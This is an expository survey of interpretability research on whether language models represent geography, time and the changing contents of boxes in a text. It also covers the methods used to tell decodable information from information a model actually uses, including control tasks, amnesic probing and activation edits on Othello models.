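Suppose we put the values for all twelve months in a grid. Every row then holds the same numbers as the row above, shifted along by one. Grids of this type have a well-known property: their principal components are sine and cosine waves. Methods like Word2Vec in effect keep the strongest components of such a grid, so the vector for month $t$ begins with two numbers proportional to

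$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi t}{12}\right), \quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi t}{12}\right)$$

The months lie on a circle both in word embeddings and in the activations of language models. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. For places on a map, the components of the representation are waves that vary slowly across the map's surface, and a linear probe can add up a few of them to approximate latitude or longitude. Karkada and colleagues prove that the error of the best linear probe falls as it uses more components, and that it falls faster for a timeline, which has one dimension, than for a map, which has two.

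The theory fits real data well. For the 48 contiguous US states, a calculation using only the distances between the states' centres produced much the same leading patterns as those found in word embeddings and a language model's activations. Even after Karkada and colleagues deleted every count of two months occurring together from the Wikipedia statistics, the resulting embeddings still arranged the months in a circle. Other words supplied the missing information, because "ski" occurs more with December and "beach" more with August. A follow-up, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry, including that of major and minor chords, which produces the circle of fifths from music theory.

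The same mechanism probably explains a result from commercial models. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, worked only with the vectors that companies such as OpenAI and Google return for a piece of text. They used the difference between the vectors of some early and some late texts as a time axis. Ranking US presidents' State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019 along such an axis put them in fairly accurate chronological order. They count this as support for Gurnee and Tegmark, but speeches from nearby years also share names and issues, which would be enough to order them.

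Gurnee and Tegmark had asked whether language models learn "superficial statistics" or representations that reflect the real world. Work by Karkada and colleagues suggests that these alternatives are poorly drawn, since even the simplest statistics produce something shaped like a map. A network can still use a map that arises this way. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models use such geometry to do sums, including sums that wrap around, such as working out which month comes five months after November. The more important questions are how good the map is and whether it contains anything beyond a list of which places belong together.

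### How much of the score is sorting by country?

The worry about country labels can be put into numbers. Take four cities: Madrid (40.4° north), Seville (37.4°), Oslo (59.9°) and Bergen (60.4°). Their average latitude is 49.5°, and the squared distances from that average add up to 456. A predictor that receives only the name of the country would guess 38.9° for both Spanish cities and 60.15° for both Norwegian ones. Its squared errors add up to 4.6, so

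$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{4.6}{456} = 0.99$$

This predictor puts Madrid and Seville at the same point and has no idea which is further north.

Barenholtz ran the same check on the full list. Predicting each place from the average coordinates of its true country gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the language models. For historical figures, the true century alone gave an R² that rounds to 1.00, because a century is a tiny part of the almost 3,000 years the list covers. An R² of 0.88 therefore shows that Llama-2-7B's activations contain a place's country, or something close to it, most of the time, but it is almost no evidence about whether they contain more than that.

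To test whether the predictions captured location within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated what was left. A predictor that uses only country labels scores 0 on this test. Averaged word vectors scored 0.06 for latitude and 0.05 for longitude, while Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 and 0.23. No predictor meaningfully ordered historical figures within centuries, where Llama-2-7B scored 0.12. Replacing each of Llama-2-7B's place predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country raised R² from 0.88 to about 0.93, so the probe's predictions of location within countries added more error than they removed.

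This result counts against the idea of a map, but it may be partly due to the way the probe was trained. Differences within countries make up only 3% or 4% of the total variation, so a probe trained on the whole world gains little accuracy by fitting them. Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything a country label could predict and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe could no longer recover coordinates, as expected, but it ordered places within countries much better, at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing whatever the static vectors contained beyond country labels lowered these figures only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2-7B therefore holds some information about where places lie within countries, and most of it isn't in the static vectors. For dates within a century, the equivalent figures were only 0.13 and 0.03.

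Gurnee and Tegmark's results for US places, which Barenholtz did not reanalyse, suggest the same. Country labels cannot distinguish places within the United States, yet the probes reached 0.80 to 0.86. State labels could account for part of this, since the argument above about countries also applies to states. For places within New York City, probes on the largest model reached only 0.36, so there is little sign of a map at that scale.

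### Leaving out whole continents

A map should also help a probe locate places far from those it was trained on. When Barenholtz left out one continent at a time, predictions from every representation were worse than always guessing the average of the true coordinates. Llama-2-7B's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both on a random split. With the Americas left out, its median longitude error was 152 degrees, nearly halfway around the globe.

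This failure is weaker evidence against a map than it seems. Almost every place in the other four continents lies east of the Americas, so the probe had to predict longitudes far outside its training data. Karkada and colleagues describe the representation of geography as a curved sheet, and a straight-line fit to one part of such a sheet will go wrong on another. A model could have an excellent map in its own coordinates and still fail this test. The result does rule out a simpler representation, in which one direction in the activations gives latitude and another gives longitude everywhere on Earth.

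The language models did better than the static vectors on the same test for dates. Barenholtz split the historical figures into five periods and left out one at a time. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia, but −0.27 for the article vectors, which had matched Llama-2-7B on a random split. A score of 0.19 is still poor, and the largest errors came in the earliest and latest periods, where the probe again had to go beyond its training range. Still, the language models' activations seem to contain some information about time that carries over to periods the probe was not trained on, unlike the static vectors.

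Barenholtz claims only that decoding scores can't show that language models have world models, not that the models lack them. The article vectors have an unfair advantage, because each already belongs to a particular Washington, while a language model must work out from the name which one is meant. They were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the lists of places. Their results show that word associations *can* produce most of the score, but not how Llama-2 produces it. The comparison also doesn't test interventions, such as the one on the time neuron, because static vectors have no processing to intervene in. The largest model that Barenholtz probed has 7 billion parameters, and much larger models might do better within countries or across continents.

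### Finer detail, and places nobody has written about

Later tests that ask models about places, instead of probing their internal states, also find good coarse geography and poor detail. In *GPSBench* (2026), models did well at matching coordinates to countries, but none reached 25% accuracy for cities. Given a city and one of its two coordinates, they got the other right to within 0.1 degrees only 8.3% of the time on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, managed 12.4%. *GPSBench* also shifted the coordinates by between 10 metres and 1 kilometre, found no drop in accuracy, and inferred that the models rely on general geographic knowledge and not on memorised pairs of coordinates and places. That inference is shaky, because a shift of 1 kilometre changes a latitude by only about a hundredth of a degree, and a memorised table that used only the leading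 digits would be just as stable.

In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test recall and generalisation separately. They trained three recent models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, using descriptions from Airbnb listings, and kept some regions out of the training data. Before this training, two of the three models scored worse than randomly chosen descriptions, perhaps partly because the scoring rewards wording that resembles a listing. After training, models given coordinates as ordinary text were the best at recalling places they had seen, while models given each location as a continuous vector, with nearby places close together, did better in the regions they hadn't seen. Written coordinates represent distance poorly because two neighbouring points can differ in several tokens. The models given coordinates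 as text apparently often treated an exact coordinate as a label to look up.

All of these tests use real cities, whose names already have associations. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing a city. They scattered 1,024 places with meaningless names over a square grid 100 kilometres wide, then further trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on sentences giving the distance and compass bearing from one place to another. No sentence gave a place's position on the grid.

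The model learned the layout almost perfectly. It gave distances between unseen pairs with an average error of 0.11% after training on 80% of the pairs, and 2.6% after training on 40%. Xia and colleagues then trained a nonlinear probe to read grid coordinates from the activations and tested it on new places. The probe was off by 1.2 kilometres on average, compared with 39 kilometres for the same model before the training.

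Word associations might still explain part of the probe's success. A place in the north-east corner appears mostly with south-westerly bearings, so the numbers near its name would already give a rough position. But a rough position probably couldn't yield distances accurate to a fraction of a percent for pairs of places that never occurred together. The simplest explanation is that the model assigns each place something equivalent to coordinates and computes distances from them. However, training used hundreds of thousands of sentences about a thousand places, and the model lost its general language abilities in the process.

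Although the model had an accurate map of where places are, it evidently lacked an accurate map of the routes between them. After Xia and colleagues trained it further on shortest routes through the city, it produced the exact shortest route between new pairs of places 84% of the time. But when they swapped one road in the middle of a route for another, it chose a valid next road in only 12% of cases. It recovered better at junctions that were common in its training data. Models trained on Manhattan taxi rides are similarly fragile. Xia and colleagues conclude that their model's knowledge of the road network is probably "fragmented and localized".

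When a text describes an unfamiliar scene, a model has to work out the layout from the text rather than recall it from training. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a small Llama model short descriptions of where objects were, such as a cup above a table with a book on the cup's left. Linear probes on the model's activations recovered the spatial relations almost perfectly. In a three-dimensional subspace of the activations, the directions for "above" and "below" were nearly opposite, and the sum of "above" and "right" had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with "diagonally above and to the right". In the full activations that similarity was 0.39, so the geometry is this regular only in a small part of them.

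To test whether the model used these directions, Tehenan and colleagues added one of them to the activations just before the model gave an object's position. The answer matched the added direction 74% of the time overall. It matched every time for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% of the time for "behind", which leaves one of the three dimensions in doubt. The edit might also have worked by making a word such as "above", which appears in both the description and the answer, more likely, without moving anything in an internal scene. Distinguishing these explanations requires stories in which the answer has to be worked out from several sentences, such as one where somebody moves an object from one box to another.

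## Do language models keep track of who and what is where in a text?

A text that describes a change rarely lists everything the change affects. A reader who learns that somebody took the only key out of a chest knows that the chest is now empty, although no sentence mentions it. Researchers call this ability entity tracking, and they usually test it with objects in boxes. Suppose a text puts a key in Box 1, a cup in Box 2 and a book in Box 3, and then describes three changes:

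| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | key | cup | book |
| Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2 | empty | cup, key | book |
| Swap the contents of Box 2 and Box 3 | empty | book | cup, key |
| Remove the cup from Box 3 | empty | book | key |

Box 3 now contains the key, but the key and Box 3 never appear in the same sentence. Only the book and the cup appear with Box 3, so a model that relied on word associations would probably choose one of those.

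### A probe that was mostly right for easy reasons

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, were the first to look for such states inside language models (a different Li studied Othello). They gave two early transformers, BART and T5, texts that described seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. They used a linear probe to predict each beaker's final contents from the activations for the words that had described its initial contents. The probe was right for about 75% of beakers, against 65% for a probe on an untrained network. It got all seven beakers right for only 14.3% of texts with T5 and 7.6% with BART.

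Li and colleagues also edited the activations. Two texts started with the same beakers, but one ended by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. They took the activations from the first text and replaced the part that described the second beaker with the same part from the second text. The edited activations did not come from any single text, but they should have represented a situation in which both beakers were empty. T5's next instruction fitted that situation 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unedited activations from the two texts.

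Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalysed the probing results and found that most of the cases were trivial. In 62.7% of them, the beaker's contents were the same as at the start. In another 24.9%, the beaker had become empty, which can be inferred from an instruction like "drain the fourth beaker" alone. The probe was right in 86.8% of these easy cases and in 3.1% of the rest. The editing experiment is open to a similar objection, because each beaker in it became empty through an instruction that named it. The edit would have had the same effect if the model only marked a beaker as drained.

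### How well models do on harder tests

Kim and Schuster designed a test without these shortcuts. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to 12 operations, each putting an object into a box, removing one, or moving one to another box. The model sees two worked examples and then completes sentences such as "Box 4 contains". An answer counts as correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. A program chose the objects at random from 100 nouns, so knowing that eggs often end up in bowls doesn't help.

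GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and the smaller Flan-T5 models mostly repeated the initial contents. Only one version of GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline that guessed among the objects mentioned in the same clauses as the box. After seven operations on a box, that model still listed the contents correctly more than a quarter of the time. Every GPT-3.5 model, all of which had trained on program code as well as text, did better than every GPT-3 model. Kim and Schuster suggest that keeping track of the values of variables helps a model predict code. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) supported the link between code training and better tracking by comparing several open models with versions that had trained on more code.

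Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, object that the boxes test is more like running a program than reading. They wrote short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, and gave them to 48 people and to models. When people had to type the object's final location, their accuracy fell from 87.2% on the simplest stories to 65.0% on the hardest ones they saw. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, stayed near 100% throughout. Pythia models reached the human level with only 410 million parameters. Models could also track objects with made-up names.

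The comparison somewhat favors the models. People had 40 seconds to read a story and then answered from memory, whereas a transformer can attend to every earlier token while it answers. The small models also had an easier task. They only had to give the correct location a higher probability than a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

Recent models still fail to track some kinds of change in long texts. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts changes to a variable into four levels of difficulty. A text can set the variable's value once, overwrite it, change it by an amount (such as adding 5), or swap it with the value of another variable. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well on the first two kinds. On the other two, they fell to chance once the text reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. A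 model can handle overwriting by finding the last sentence that sets the variable, but for additions and swaps it has to combine information from many sentences.

In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026), ten models read documents in which five people swapped rooms 1,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the right final rooms for all five test documents, two other models for four, and the remaining five for at most one. Five documents are too few to rank the models. When Lee asked seven models only to list who swapped with whom, and had a simple program work out the rooms, all seven got every document right. The models could read each event, and the ones that had failed without the program had trouble combining the events.

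Written reasoning helps models a lot with combining events. On a related task with rearrangements of five items, a 27-billion-parameter model was right in 3 of 100 cases after just two events when it had to answer immediately. When it could write intermediate steps, it was right in 96.

### Tags that tie an object to its box

Before a model can follow changes, it needs a way to record which object goes with which box. After it has read that the key is in Box 1 and the cup in Box 2, its activations contain two objects and two boxes, and something has to pair them up. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, proposes that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract tag, a "binding ID". In simplified form, the activations for the first pair are sums of two vectors:

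$$Z_{\text{Box 1}} = f_E(\text{Box 1}) + b_E(1), \qquad Z_{\text{key}} = f_A(\text{key}) + b_A(1)$$

The $f$ vectors encode what the thing is, and the $b$ vectors are tags that mark it as part of pair 1. When a question mentions Box 1, the model finds the box's tag and retrieves the object with the same tag. If so, swapping the stored activations of the key and the cup should not change the answer, because each object's tag moves with it. Feng and Steinhardt confirmed that the model still paired the key with Box 1 after the swap. If it had relied on the activations' positions in the text, it would have answered with the cup.

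### Looking back for the answer, and for what a character knows

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the retrieval in more detail. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B, a model with 80 layers, the answer comes about as follows:

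1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for the characters and objects carry tags for their order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second.
2. In layers 33 to 38, these tags are also present at the tokens for the drinks. The token "coffee" now carries an address (second character, second object) as well as a tag of its own (second drink).
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their tags reach the last token. Attention matches them with the address at "coffee" and brings back the tag "second drink".
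4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that tag to find the second drink and fetches the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each such retrieval a lookback. A computer program does something similar when it stores the location of a value and reads the value only when needed.

Their best evidence comes from copying activations between stories. They ran the model on a second story that mentioned Carla first and had different drinks, so that the correct answer was "tea", the first drink. They then copied the last token's activation into the run on the original story. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", because the activation already contained the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At those layers, the activation held an instruction to retrieve the first drink, which is beer in the original story.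 A stored association between Carla and a particular drink could not produce this result.

The stories also test whether the model distinguishes what is true from what a character knows. When asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the model should answer "unknown", unless the text says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, in which case it should answer "coffee". Prakash and colleagues found that the model gives the sentence about who sees whom its own tag and looks up that tag when it processes the question. When they replaced the activations for a sentence in which Bob sees nothing with those for one in which he sees everything, the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. They think the lookup retrieves the tag of the observed character, but they can't confirm this using stories with only two characters.

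Psychologists call the ability to track other people's beliefs theory of mind, and usually test it with false beliefs. In a typical test, somebody puts an object in one place and leaves, another person moves it, and a child has to say where the first person will look. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-4 solved about as many such tasks as six-year-olds. But the older GPT-3.5 often went wrong after small changes to the tasks. For example, a character who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" will expect chocolate unless the bag is transparent, and GPT-3.5 often missed this difference. Bob's case is simpler because he has no belief about the cup. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears with another set of stories, but their main experiments are better evidence that a model can track who knows what than that it can work out what a mistaken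 person would do.

### Several ways to find the right pair

Retrieval by order of appearance works less well in a long list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, tested nine models on ten tasks and found that it is reliable for pairs near the beginning or end and vague for those in the middle. Models make up for this with two other mechanisms. Take the question of which box holds the cup:

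- The *positional* mechanism looks for the box in, say, the second pair.
- The *lexical* mechanism looks for the box whose partner is the word "cup".
- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer that leads straight to the answer, "Box 2".

A formula that combined all three agreed with the models' predictions about 95% of the time. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) offers a reason for the vagueness. The positional addresses number the facts in a text in the order they appear, and the addresses for facts in the middle of a list lie closer together, so a model can more easily confuse them.

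With these three mechanisms, a model can look up a pair that the text has stated without representing the scene, but it also has to handle changes.

### Two algorithms for sequences of swaps

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), by Li, Guo and Andreas, studied changes in their purest form. The researchers trained transformers on sequences of rearrangements, such as swaps, and had them output the arrangement after each one. If $a_0, a_1, \dots$ are the rearrangements, the state after step $t$ is their product:

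$$s_t = a_0 a_1 a_2 \cdots a_t$$

A transformer has a fixed number of layers and would soon run out if it applied the swaps one at a time. The networks instead used a shortcut called an associative scan, which combines neighboring swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. This works because the grouping doesn't matter: $a_0 a_1 a_2 a_3 = (a_0 a_1)(a_2 a_3)$. Suppose there are three boxes and the swaps are 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 1 with 2, and 2 with 3. The first two swaps together send the contents of Box 1 to Box 3, those of Box 2 to Box 1, and those of Box 3 to Box 2. The last two do the same. Combining the two results sends the contents of Box 1 to Box 2, those of Box 2 to Box 3, and those of Box 3 to Box 1. Four swaps take two rounds of combining, and 1,000 swaps would take ten.

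Some of the networks learned a second algorithm, which first works out whether the number of swaps is even or odd. Each arrangement can be reached by an even number of swaps or by an odd number, but never by both. For example, if three objects are swapped four times, three of the six possible arrangements are ruled out because four is even. These networks then used a scan to choose among the remaining arrangements. Networks that used only the scan tended to generalise better to longer sequences.

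Both algorithms compute the actual state, but neither follows the story event by event as a person would. Lee explains that theorists have shown, assuming a standard conjecture, that no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can track rearrangements of five items over arbitrarily long texts. A transformer can overcome this limit by writing out intermediate steps.

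### Updating while reading, or assembling when asked

Li, Guo and Andreas trained their networks to output every state, so the networks had to compute them all. Training on ordinary text doesn't require a language model to do this. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do instead, mainly using CodeLlama-13B, a model trained on text and code.

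Tang and colleagues trained two sets of linear probes on the activation of the last token before the answer, the "the" in "Box 1 contains the". The first set predicted which box each object was in, which a model that tracked the whole scene would represent. The second predicted only whether each object was in the box that the question asked about. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set was right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. The second was right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tang and colleagues also could not find a box's updated contents in the activations for the sentence describing the change. They conclude that models gather the relevant information all at once, when the question shows which box matters.

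A failed linear probe is weak evidence by itself, since the black-and-white probes for Othello failed on a network that did represent the board. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion from interventions. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then swaps the contents of R and S and asks about R. Information about the sock went to the final token directly from the place where the text first mentioned it. If the model had rewritten the scene after the swap, the sock would have been stored with Box R, and the answer would have come from there. Intervening at the end of the question also had a stronger effect than intervening at the end of the sentence about the swap.

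On their account, the model leaves the original pairs as they were and keeps a short note of the swap. With tags 0, 1 and 2 for the three pairs, the note amounts to a rule for changing tags:

$$\rho(0) = 1, \quad \rho(1) = 0, \quad \rho(2) = 2$$

For a question about Box R, the model starts from tag 0, the rule turns it into 1, and the model retrieves the object with tag 1, the sock. In the Gemma model studied most closely, 38 of the 672 attention heads (the units that carry out attention) were enough to give the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

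*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) found the same pattern in texts that give a thing one colour in reality and another in a painting. The activations for a thing encoded its own colours only slightly more clearly than the colours of another thing in the text, and this difference disappeared after about 16 unrelated sentences. The model apparently retrieves the colour from the original sentence when needed.

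Prakash and colleagues give a plausible reason for this. A model processes the text before it gets the question, and resolving every possible question in advance would be wasteful. Labeling the pieces of information so that they can be retrieved at a later token takes less computation. Othello-GPT differs because its next prediction depends on most of the board after every move.

### Does it matter when the answer is computed?

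The evidence so far suggests that, before the question arrives, a model's activations hold labelled pieces of the text and records of changes, but not the resulting contents of each box. Two texts that reach the same arrangement through different changes would therefore leave different records, while a coherent world model should treat them alike. The case that the model represents the situation would be strong if it updated every box as it read, because its activations would then hold the current arrangement, much as an Othello model's activations hold the state of the board.

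One can reply that the timing is unimportant. A bank that stored only deposits and withdrawals, and added them up whenever a customer asked for the balance, would still be keeping track of the money. People may not maintain a full picture either. Drożdż and Heilbron cite evidence that readers often use shallow, "good-enough" strategies, and their participants did worse the more objects they had to follow. On this view, the test is whether the procedure gives the right answer for every sequence of events.

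Tang and colleagues found that when a text says an object was removed from a box, CodeLlama marks the object as "removed" without tracking which box it came from. This always works in the standard boxes test, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object. But it should cause specific mistakes on other texts, so the researchers wrote texts to provoke them. The table shows how often the model wrongly left the object out of its answer.

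| What the text does | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a hat from a box that never held it, then asks about the box that does | 84% | 49% |
| Removes a pill from one box, then asks about another box with a pill in it | 56% | 27% |
| Removes a peach, puts it in another box, then asks about that box | 62% | 1% |

The first row is the least telling, since a person might also be unsure how to interpret an instruction to remove a hat that isn't there. An unclear instruction doesn't explain the error in the second row, where removing an item from one place also cancels the same item elsewhere. When Tang and colleagues erased the mark from the activations, the models named the missing pill in about three quarters of the cases they had got wrong, so the mark was a cause of the error.

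The larger model made fewer of these mistakes, and almost none in the third test. All the models whose internals these studies examined are also far weaker than the best current ones, so the flaw may have disappeared since. But newer models have trouble with long sequences of swaps, which would be expected if they also gather the relevant events at the end, because every swap is relevant and there are too many to combine at once.

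Models that write out their reasoning get around this. The 27-billion-parameter model in Lee's test wrote down the state after each event, and for texts with 64 events it got every state right in 23 of 25 cases. Such a model does update a state, but it keeps that state in its own text. Each step needs only the last arrangement and the next event, which is a small enough problem for a lookback to solve.

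## How can we tell whether a model uses what can be decoded from it?

A probe can succeed by computing the answer itself or by reading information that the rest of the network ignores. Researchers have separate checks for these two possibilities. The edits they use to show that a model relies on a representation can also give misleading results.

### What a probe can work out by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can do without help from the model. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a past-tense verb, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. A probe can get a random tag right only by recognising the word and memorising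 its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks its selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units gained 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Its high score on real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The word is probably easier to identify from the first layer, and knowing the word is often enough to guess its part of speech.

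The random-tag test has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same random tag, so the ideal probe for the random task would just memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its own probing method scored 74% on random tags, although other experiments in the paper suggested that the method itself contributed little to its performance.

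Random word tags also guard against only one shortcut, and other tasks have different ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on the real labels, shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

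Untrained networks are another common baseline, but they are sometimes too easy to beat. When Nanda and colleagues probed an untrained version of Othello-GPT, the probes got about 35% of squares right, no better than picking one of the three labels at random. Always guessing the most common contents of each square at that point in the game gave 61.8%. Linear probes for black and white scored modestly above that, at 75%, while probes for "mine" and "yours" scored far above it, at 99.6%. For maps, static word embeddings provided a similarly harder baseline and accounted for much of the score.

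### Changing the rules and probing again

None of these baselines deals well with a probe that learns the rules of a domain and replays the events. Jin and Rinard designed a control for this case in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023). They trained a transformer on 500,000 short programs for Karel, a robot that moves around an 8 × 8 grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. In the training text, each program followed five pairs of grids, which showed the state before and after the program ran but none of the states in between. The trained network wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new tasks. Jin and Rinard then used probes to try to read off the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it after each instruction.

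Jin and Rinard tested whether the activations held only the starting grids and the instructions so far, and the probe had learned to run the program itself. If so, a new probe should learn just as easily to run the program in a language where the same instructions mean something else. They kept the activations the same and worked out where the robot would have gone under two sets of changed meanings. One swaps left and right turns. The other changes every instruction, so that "turn right" moves the robot forward and "move" turns it left. The table gives each probe's combined accuracy for the robot's current state.

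| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the changed meanings, so the activations must contain more than a list of instructions that fits both sets of meanings equally well. The control also detected a case where the probe was working out the meanings itself. Early in training, when the network kept producing a handful of programs, probes scored equally well with the real and changed meanings.

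The differences are small, though, and the most powerful probe still reached 76.1% in a language the network had never learned. That probe may have translated from a representation of the robot's real state, or run much of the program itself, and we can't tell which from these scores. The scores also don't show that the network uses the robot's state to write programs. Probe accuracy rose in step with the share of correct programs during the second half of training, which suggests a connection but doesn't establish one.

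### Erasing information

A direct way to test for use is to remove the information and see what gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, and deleted the direction it relied on. For a direction $w$ of length 1, the activation $h$ becomes

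$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

They then trained a new classifier on what remained, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows how often BERT's top guess for a hidden word was right.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Hidden words right, no change | Property erased | Random directions erased |
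|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 84.4% | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.5% | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| Grammatical role | 71.2% | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The probe reads part of speech and phrase starts almost equally well, but only erasing part of speech substantially lowers BERT's accuracy. The row for grammatical role is uninformative because the procedure had to delete so many directions that deleting random ones lowered accuracy just as much. Without that control, BERT would have seemed to depend heavily on grammatical role. When the word was visible in the input, erasing phrase starts raised BERT's accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%. In that setting, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with the loss of accuracy from erasure, though this is weak evidence of a general pattern because it covers only six properties.

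Erasing a property may also remove others correlated with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the later part of the network and retrained it. This restored performance for part of speech but not for grammatical role. The method also removes only what a linear classifier can find, at the layer where the researchers apply it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them by the last one.

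### A board that no longer matters

The same thing happens in Othello. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained an eight-layer network on random games. Linear probes read 99.5% of squares correctly from each of the last three layers. The researchers then took positions with two possible next moves, ran the network on one move, and changed its activations at a single layer until the probe decoded the board after the other. If the network uses the board at that layer, its predictions should come to resemble those for the other move. This happened in the middle layers, mostly early in the game. The edit had no visible effect in the last two layers, even though the probes were just as accurate there.

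This is probably because the network has already computed the legal moves from the board by then. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so information about the board stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A probe would therefore decode the board most accurately from the last layers, where the board has the least effect on the model's output.

Hazineh and colleagues also trained a network with a single layer. It chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read most of the board from it, but editing this internal board did not change the moves as it should have. The network apparently chooses its moves by some other means, with the decodable board as a by-product.

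A failed edit can mislead as much as a successful one. Hazineh and colleagues changed one layer at a time, and in the original Othello-GPT a later layer sometimes undid the change. Their edits also had little effect late in the game, so they proposed that the network might rely on surface statistics there instead. But when Nanda and colleagues edited the original network at every layer in 1,000 late positions, they got 0.112 errors on average, about as few as in the rest of the game, so the network's representation of the board was still affecting its moves.

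### A map that a language model can't put to work

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found idle information in general language models. They arranged unrelated words on a grid or along a line and showed a model a long random walk between neighbours. The model never saw the layout. Here is a small version:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
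| apple | river | chair |
| cloud | spoon | horse |
| piano | glove | stone |

A walk on the grid might produce the sequence "apple river spoon glove piano cloud". After several hundred such words, the activations for words that are close together on the grid tend to be close together too. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this for three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2, with up to 27 billion parameters, on layouts of 16 and 25 words.

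They then tested whether the models could use the layout. The models reliably chose a neighbouring word when the walk formed the start of their own reply and they only had to continue it. The models often failed when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word after a few formatting tokens. The activations reflected the grid about equally well in both cases.

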